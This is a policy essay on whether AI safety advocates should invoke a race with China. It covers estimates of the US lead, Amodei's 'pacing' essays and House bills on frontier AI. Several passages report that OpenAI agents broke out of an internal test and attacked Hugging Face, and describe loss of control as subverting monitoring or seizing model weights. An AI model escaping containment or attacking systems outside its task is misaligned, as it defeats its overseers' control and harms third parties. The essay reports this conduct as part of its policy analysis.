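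A country can also widen its lead by holding its rival back. In the 2024 exchange, one participant recalled that some supporters of export controls liked them partly because they set China back without directly advancing American AI. In the example, a chip control that worked would reduce the rival's chance and leave the 5% unchanged. This explains why somebody who feared runaway AI might support chip controls and oppose a Manhattan Project, though the reasoning assumes that the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks.

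### How much time the lead contains

By 2026 several analysts had tried to measure the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, from published techniques and from methods that others have already shown to work, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer tests might not reduce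 the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also get access to the new models later.

The lead in computing power is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times China's total, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine and argues that computing power is America's real advantage. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could then match China's pace with a fraction of its computers and use the rest for safety and security work, or to run more AI.

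Parrack also points out that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it. American companies are not on track to keep out a determined state, so they would have to spend part of any slowdown improving their security. Aschenbrenner had the same worry in 2024, but he wanted companies to tighten security so that the United States could win the race, while Parrack counts the extra time to do so as a benefit of slowing down.

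These estimates support the view that the United States could use some of its lead over China for safety work. They are rough, though, and Parrack's holds only if export controls remain effective and China does not pool its computers while American companies keep theirs separate.

### What Amodei wrote in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He wrote that if companies used an extra year or two for alignment before models reached critical levels, this could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously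 wrong. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much.

His plan was for companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, for companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing did not mean halting development, and he promised that America could do it without giving up its lead.

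Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the central passage of Amodei's plan, which says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China. If they slowed more, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", to give democracies "breathing room". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he made the familiar requests that Washington not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and that it crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds a request to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

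Amodei hoped for a year or two, but if the lead is six or seven months, his own rule allows democracies only about that much. The rest would have to come from a wider lead, Chinese companies slowing down because they had less to copy, or an agreement with Beijing.

Amodei revised his view of what cooperation could include. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found that he described cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies. Three months later he proposed approaching China too. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels of coordination, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. He was cautious and stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance. Still, he was now proposing talks during the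 race, whereas in 2024 he had imagined adversaries coming to terms after the democracies had won.

Amodei also changed his account of what the lead is for. In January 2025 he described it as a route to a lasting advantage, and in September 2026 as time to spend on safety, which is Aschenbrenner's argument. But he did not revise his claim that democracies must stay ahead, or the chip policy that follows from it. Anthropic had made the claim just as flatly in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, writing that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying AI. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei still asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it.

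Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The safety argument needs one, because a government that always wants a larger lead never uses it to make time for safety work, and then the lead adds nothing to safety.

Amodei answered part of this in a second essay at the end of November. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to restrain China. He backed three bills on chips. He also still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. His other reasons were that a pause would delay AI's benefits and that he believes companies can build AI safely.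 thezvi asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would not, then his opposition to a pause doesn't depend on China, and no lead over China would persuade him to stop.

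## The case that the China argument was a strategic mistake

Several people who share Amodei's fear of runaway AI think that safety advocates should never have argued from competition with China. They object whether advocates believe the argument or use it as a tactic, because their concern is what happens once officials accept it. They make five criticisms: the natural response to a race is to speed up, talk of a race helps opponents of regulation more than it helps advocates, it misdescribes China, it makes a real race more likely, and it deprives advocates of the allies and agreements they need.

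### Speed as the remedy

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from the theory of securitisation that the emergency measures a government takes depend on what it wants to protect and from what. Officials will seek supremacy if they want to protect the United States from China, but restraint if they want to protect humanity from a technology.

The essay takes its evidence from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers that people had presented as threats to all of humanity, including atomic weapons, the ozone hole and AI. Where the great powers failed to act, arguments about national survival had usually prevailed over arguments about common danger. After 1945, for instance, governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb. The powers did better, at least in part, on the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear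 proliferation. But no country gave up military power by protecting the ozone layer, so low stakes may explain that success just as well as the idea of a common danger does.

By one critical essay's count, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. The critical essay argues that a government persuaded by such writing would rule out a pause or a joint international project before anyone had examined them.

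Aschenbrenner answered that a lead would give the United States time to be careful. The essay replies that to get the lead, a government must convince itself that falling behind would be fatal, and to use the lead, it must then stop believing this. During the Cold War, Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed. This is a serious problem for the lead argument, especially as nobody in Washington could tell Qian how far ahead would be far enough. Amodei did say in November 2026 that the lead was large enough for reasonable precautions, so at least one supporter of the argument could recognise a sufficient lead, but he runs a company and the essay is about governments.

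The China argument supports chip controls as well as faster American AI development. But it gives advocates no reason to restrain American developers, because chip controls don't require them to test their models.

### An argument that opponents can use more easily

An advocate who uses "we must stay ahead of China" to support a safety rule must also argue that the country should give up part of its lead to be more cautious. A lobbyist who opposes the rule needs only the first claim. Almost every rule takes some time or money, so the lobbyist can use that claim against almost all of them.

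*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that fear of falling behind has become "a powerful political argument against AI regulation". It describes a view, shared by both parties, that any rule must not hamper America's ability to outcompete China. An advocate who accepts that condition has to show that a safety rule imposes almost no burden, which isn't true of many useful rules.

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), Grace Werner, who later proposed the dual-track strategy with Miles Brundage, wrote that AI companies had moved from describing AI as a benefit to humanity to describing it as a contest between nations. She argued that this shift helped them avoid unwanted rules and attract government support. In an opinion article on AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI used "we" for both himself and the United States. Lawmakers who also treat the two as one will find it hard to restrain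 OpenAI without seeming to hold back the United States.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Anton Leicht argued that leading developers could use close ties with the security agencies to keep out new competitors, who would struggle to match their government contacts and secure facilities. Safety advocates would get none of these benefits. Leicht thought the security argument attracted them because Republicans might accept it.

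The companies hardly needed to learn this argument from advocates, since Zuckerberg was using it before CSET existed. Lobbyists would probably have used it against California's AI safety bill in 2024 whatever the advocates had said. If advocates had kept quiet about China, fewer people with security credentials would also have been available to explain why a particular rule wouldn't make America lose its lead.

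This reply clears advocates of most of the blame for the lobbying, but it doesn't make the tactic a good one. Advocates who had endorsed the race could dispute how much delay a rule would cause, but unlike other advocates, they couldn't dispute whether the delay mattered.

### What the argument assumes about China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has made the best-known criticism of the argument's factual basis. Transformer quotes him calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that the winner dominates everybody else) a "dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts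 China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

The United States and China compete over chips, markets and weapons, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, Washington could slow it by regulating companies under its own jurisdiction, without any concession from Beijing. Talk of a race with China leads lawmakers to overlook that option.

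The word "China" makes the mistake easier to make. Somebody who says that China is buying up chips might mean a ministry, the army, the internet company Alibaba or smugglers, who all want chips for different reasons. If the speaker names the buyer, listeners can ask whether that buyer wants the chips to pursue global dominance or to run an ordinary business.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) claims both that the contest "isn't a race" and that it "isn't worth running". The second claim could be true even if the first is false. Mark Brakel, who was director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gives a reason for the second claim in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). He pointed out that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it, and that Aschenbrenner himself considered the control of much smarter systems an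 unsolved problem. If the winner can't control what it builds, it hardly matters which country wins.

Supporters of the lead argument can answer that it doesn't depend on Beijing racing. China's government could take over a powerful model from a Chinese company whatever its original purpose, so capability matters more than present intentions. Transformer also acknowledges that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI say they want AGI, although they invest far less than their American counterparts.

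A shortage of chips may partly explain why China's plans are modest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. If that is the main reason, China's ambitions could grow once it had more chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh might then be right about what China is doing now, but China would be doing it partly because of chip controls that American fear of China helped to produce.

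### How talk of a race could start one

Critics also argue that the story of an AI race with China could become true because people believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge thought this effect mattered more than whether the story was accurate.

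Werner argued that Chinese leaders can also read the warnings American companies address to Congress. If those leaders accept that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, they have two sensible responses. They can try to catch up by any available means, including stealing models, or try to halt everyone's progress, for instance by attacking Taiwan and disrupting the supply of advanced chips. American officials would then cite the response as proof that they had been right to worry.

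As evidence, Werner cited Beijing's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and the $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry that it announced in May 2024. But she described these as retaliation for American trade restrictions, so they don't show that talk alone can provoke Beijing. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, which suggests that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway.

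Brakel thought the worst response would be war. Aschenbrenner had compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and Brakel expected China and Russia to attack first if they thought the United States was about to gain that kind of advantage. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that America could avoid a pre-emptive attack only if China failed to notice the enormous American AI project until too late, but that if China were so inattentive, America would have nobody to race. The argument is incomplete, since Chinese leaders might notice and still prefer second place to a war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped to prevent such a war through mutual fear of sabotage.

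The obvious objection is that Chinese leaders can see American data centres, spending and models for themselves. The forum essay accepts that material facts affect which issues become security issues, but argues that what people say is decisive. It doesn't show that this is true of AI, and advocates' speeches may have had very little effect on Beijing.

But this objection is hard to reconcile with the practical defence, which credits a small group's ideas about AI with changing American chip policy. Beijing could hardly ignore a change of that size, so defenders who claim more influence in Washington also take on more responsibility for China's reaction.

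### Lost allies and harder agreements

Many of the measures advocates want, such as a pause or a shared limit on dangerous training, need China's agreement. Advocates who have told Congress that Beijing will do anything to dominate the world can't easily recommend signing a treaty with it. The forum essay's example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because neither side trusted the other, and partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union wouldn't agree to stop building its own first. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a deal over AI might be easier than one over the bomb, provided governments negotiate before they come to see AI as a matter of survival.

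Brakel granted that cooperation would be foolish if China raced ahead regardless, so his case depended on a debate inside China. In September 2024 he judged that the scientists and officials who wanted caution were winning that debate for the moment. He argued that Washington should strengthen their position by keeping China in the technical talks between national AI safety institutes, where experts could work on tests and on keeping AI under human control, though he expected the disputes over Taiwan and trade to continue.

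The China argument may also put off allies and some Americans. Werner thought that America's trade wars had already led its allies in Europe and East Asia to expect little regard for their economic interests. "America must lead" is unlikely to appeal to a researcher in Berlin who would support the same safety tests for everybody's sake, or to an American who worries about surveillance and military AI. Scientists can lose influence too. *Against Aschenbrenner* describes how physicists who wanted restraint after the Second World War were shut out of decisions once the security establishment had taken charge of atomic energy.

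Brundage and Werner's dual-track proposal responds to part of this criticism. But advocates would need such talks to produce limits on AI, and the 2024 Geneva meeting produced none.

The China argument wins some domestic allies and loses others. Werner criticised it, but called competition with China "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning support from both parties. This is a large concession to the practical defence, but it is limited because she was writing about how AI companies obtain government resources. A message that gets Congress to pay for data centres won't necessarily get it to pass safety rules.

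### The objection from safety engineering

Other critics distrust the AI safety movement itself. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race has lowered the safety standard that military AI has to meet. The institute is critical of the power of AI companies.

Engineers usually judge a dangerous system against a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the method to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He also thought technical experts should estimate the risks, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

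Governments have not agreed on thresholds of this kind for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies and AI safety organisations have therefore set their own, and have used the race with China and the risk of human extinction to justify relaxing the usual ones. Ordinary failures seem minor compared with defeat or extinction, so the armed forces may adopt a system that wouldn't pass a conventional safety review. On this account, the loss-of-control argument does as much harm as the China-race argument. The two researchers also object that AI developers use engineering terms such as "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) in ways that strip them of their original meaning.

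The criticism applies to AE Studio's promise of better weapons, but not to PauseAI or the many advocates who want stricter testing before anyone uses a system. There is also a technical difficulty, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor part or a targeting system fails, but nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate the chance of losing control of a system smarter than its makers.

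Starr's career also complicates the claim that a race leads only to speed. He developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and supported Truman's decision to use the bomb. A country can therefore compete for its survival and still keep safety standards, at least when regulators already have the authority to set them.

### How much of the security argument the critics reject

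Most of the critics object to the China version of the security argument but leave room for other versions. Khlaaf and Myers West use one, warning that poorly tested AI would give China and other adversaries weaknesses to exploit in American defence systems. Brakel presents cooperation as better for America's national interest. Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage, but objects to the way companies talk about it. *Against Aschenbrenner* accepts that AGI is a threat that may justify emergency measures, as long as governments act to protect humanity. It would leave many practical steps, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, to ordinary politics.

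These critics could therefore support an advocate who warned Congress about runaway AI, and some could support one who warned about bioweapons. The forum essay's objection would still apply if officials responded by moving AI policy behind closed doors.

In 2025 Leicht came closest to rejecting every version of the national-security argument, because he objected to any rapid transfer of decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the security agencies. Officials could then dismiss outside experts for not having seen the classified evidence, and voters would have no way to check. Once defence contracts and budgets depended on the arrangement, it would be very hard to undo. He also thought it might damage a commercial industry already ahead of China's, limit other countries' access to AI, and turn competition between companies into more reckless competition between armies. Most of these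 harms would follow from a fear of bioweapons as much as from a fear of China. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise warns that treating AI as a security threat too early could cause unnecessary escalation in cyberspace.

Leicht thought in 2025 that the transfer was avoidable. The Pentagon was spending little on AI by its own standards, and he imagined free-market Republicans, opponents of foreign entanglements and safety advocates resisting the transfer together. He worried that people who called it inevitable were helping to bring it about, because others would rewrite their proposals on that assumption. But he conceded the practical defence of the China argument, that Republicans had little appetite for regulating a commercial technology and might have more for making a strategic one safe.

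By 2026 Leicht had concluded, in *Locked Down*, that the change would happen. He now recommended "securitisation-compatible" advocacy that tried to spread the resulting power around. He wanted civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, Congress to pass a law quickly, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing models that the intelligence agencies couldn't claim to be the only experts.

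Leicht's shift is smaller than it looks, because he had allowed in 2025 that an outside shock could overcome the obstacles. The shocks he described in 2026 were mostly about misuse and loss of control: an attack by OpenAI on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered, Anthropic models that could undermine critical infrastructure, and small banks' cybersecurity fears, which reached the Treasury secretary. China came up mainly because the leading open models, which anyone can download and alter, were Chinese and therefore easier to restrict. On Leicht's account, then, security officials took up AI in 2026 chiefly because the systems had become visibly dangerous, and advocates in 2018 or 2023 had no such incidents to point to.

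## Whether lawmakers listened when China was left out

The practical defence of invoking China fails if advocates who left it out did about as well as those who included it. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers heard several arguments for AI safety that left China out. They held hearings and wrote bills in response to some of them, and the Senate once voted almost unanimously against what the AI industry wanted. But by December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

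### The extinction warnings of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The chairman, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was sympathetic. He quoted Altman's earlier writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

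Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. A few Chinese scientists also signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They very likely would not have signed a warning about Beijing.

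In July Bengio and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee. Amodei concentrated on misuse and warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a large biological attack. He also advised the senators to secure the chip supply chain so that the United States kept its lead. Even in the year when extinction was in the headlines, one of the most prominent witnesses used part of the argument about racing China.

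Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that September. They proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced models, along with export controls against China and Russia. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, devoted one of his closed-door forums in December to doomsday scenarios. His guests included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. But the firmest recommendation in the roadmap that Schumer's group published in May 2024 was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development, and the group left safety rules to the committees.

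Within months, the extinction argument had gone beyond polite meetings and reached the leaders of a subcommittee and the Senate majority leader. It didn't lead to a law, but Congress passed no general privacy law in those years either, so the subject of extinction can't fully explain the failure. Defenders of the national-security argument do have one good comparison. The big technology law that Congress did pass, in April 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

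### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

Orpheus was briefing congressional staff while all this was in the news, and found sympathy but few plans to act. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London that wants to prevent superintelligence, has warned politicians directly about extinction on a larger scale. It reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers since late 2024, and by that December more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to warnings about extinction, but poor evidence about Washington, because Britain isn't competing with China for first place in AI and a British MP who supports strict rules gives up less than a member of Congress would. Backing the call also doesn't commit an MP to vote for such rules.

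MIRI's president, Nate Soares, drew a similar lesson from his own conversations, and in 2025 he urged other advocates to state their fears plainly because listeners react badly to a speaker who seems ashamed of the subject. AE Studio drew a different lesson from its meetings with Republicans, but neither tried the other's pitch on the same people.

Hawley and Blumenthal are a better test because they stayed interested after the press coverage faded. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to enter them in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would look for loss of control and for use by hostile states or terrorists, and the bill also listed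 damage to civil liberties and the labour market as risks.

Hawley is a China hawk who had introduced legislation that January to cut American AI off from China, but he was also willing to restrain American companies for reasons that had little to do with beating China. This counts against the claim that Republicans accept safety only as part of the race with China. Still, he was one senator, and the bill went to committee.

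### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Supporters of the moratorium had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but the people who defeated it mostly raised other issues. State attorneys general and Republican governors defended states' powers, parents' groups wanted to keep laws that protect children online, and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn spoke up for musicians whose voices AI could copy. Safety advocates also lobbied against the moratorium, but their warnings about catastrophe were a small part of the campaign.

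The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws overstates the opposition to it. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. It is also easier to win a vote to leave the states alone than a vote for a new federal rule. Still, the Senate had heard the China-race argument from well-funded advocates, and a coalition that said little about China defeated them.

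Supporters of state AI laws had to keep defending their win. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a House draft proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, wrote a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, along with child protection plans for popular chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He had persuaded Republican legislators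 and voters without invoking China, but neither group could overrule the White House.

### Bannon's letter

In May 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed an open letter asking the president to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before their release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes the letter's organiser, Humans First, as a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve people rather than replace them. Its supporters took up the issue because they worried about jobs, children and local data centres, and some religious conservatives regard AI as a false god.

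Trump had been about to sign a much weaker order, under which companies could volunteer their models for testing. That week he postponed it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed an order for voluntary reviews in early June. Bannon and his allies got a voluntary version of the testing they wanted, which officials had been negotiating for weeks before the letter appeared.

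Republican voters seem to have been closer to Bannon than to Trump. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published the day after the postponement, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its polls deserve some caution. But an argument can leave out China and still appeal to national security, as the second question did.

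### The bills of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI, each with sponsors from both parties.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The comparison below draws on the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the number of calculations that go into training a model as a rough measure of the model's scale.

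| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and more again at $10 billion |
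| Duties | Keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit; the largest hire a licensed outside verifier |
| Emergency power | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if catastrophe is imminent |
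| Top penalties | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order, which is a crime if wilful |
| State laws | No general override | Blocks new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

Both bills would write loss of control into law. The Kill Switch Act defines it as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The definition requires no minimum level of harm, though any order must be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

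The FRONTIER Act puts more weight on prevention. The outside verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A verifier who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Department. Emergency orders would lapse after 45 days, or after 90 if the department made a formal finding.

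The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through Commerce Department orders, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security.

The Kill Switch Act also has a gap that affects its sponsors' main example, the attack on Hugging Face. It does not cover incidents in structured testing, and it applies to systems that companies offer to others. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the attack began in an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better because it covers internal use. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, a month after the breach,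 one of that act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was asking for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containment.

### How the sponsors argued for them

The breach brought publicity to bills that their sponsors had already written. The text of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, though critics in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) worried that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Moran had drafted another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by June 23. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported at the time.

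Reason's other objection is harder to answer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that officials could use a shutdown order quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also feared that companies would do no more than meet the government's standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

Neither the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act nor the supporters they quoted mentioned China in the bill's announcement. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu warned that powerful systems "can go rogue", and Moran, a Republican, talked about stewardship and keeping humans in control. The office also complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because no law was written for that purpose.

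Advocates still used some of the language of competition. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who now ran an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, promised that a braking system would let American AI accelerate. The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry called shutdown powers a national security necessity "to guarantee American leadership in AI". Connor Leahy, the American director of ControlAI, said first that the government must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security, and then that the risk of human extinction needed more work. ControlAI is known for talking about extinction, so this order suggests that even advocates who speak openly about that risk expect a security argument to help with a bill.

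The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors came closer to making the China-race argument. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin of Indiana cited the breach and argued that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". These Republicans were using the race as a reason for rules, as defenders of the China argument had hoped, so we can't learn from the bill what happens when lawmakers leave the race out entirely.

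Safety groups were divided over the FRONTIER Act because it limited state laws. The June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years, which Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called a "generational mistake". His group bought advertisements in Trahan's home state to press her on it. The July version was narrower. AVERI, an institute that wants compulsory audits, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases as the strongest AI safety proposal so far, while ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, points out that the bill had dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers, so anybody could report a danger to the government, but employees might lose their jobs for doing so.

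Trahan then moved towards the critics. On November 19 she released an outline that would make federal law a floor, overriding only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

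Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as referred to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and the Kill Switch Act was with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the session. House Democrats had just elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so he will have a say in the next Congress's agenda if he doesn't get one.

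### What voters said in November 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities.

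These figures combine AI and data centres, and most of the anger seems to have been about data centres. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the same researchers, 65% opposed having data centres nearby. When asked why, 28% of people mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Somebody who votes against a data centre because of its water use may have no opinion about runaway AI systems.

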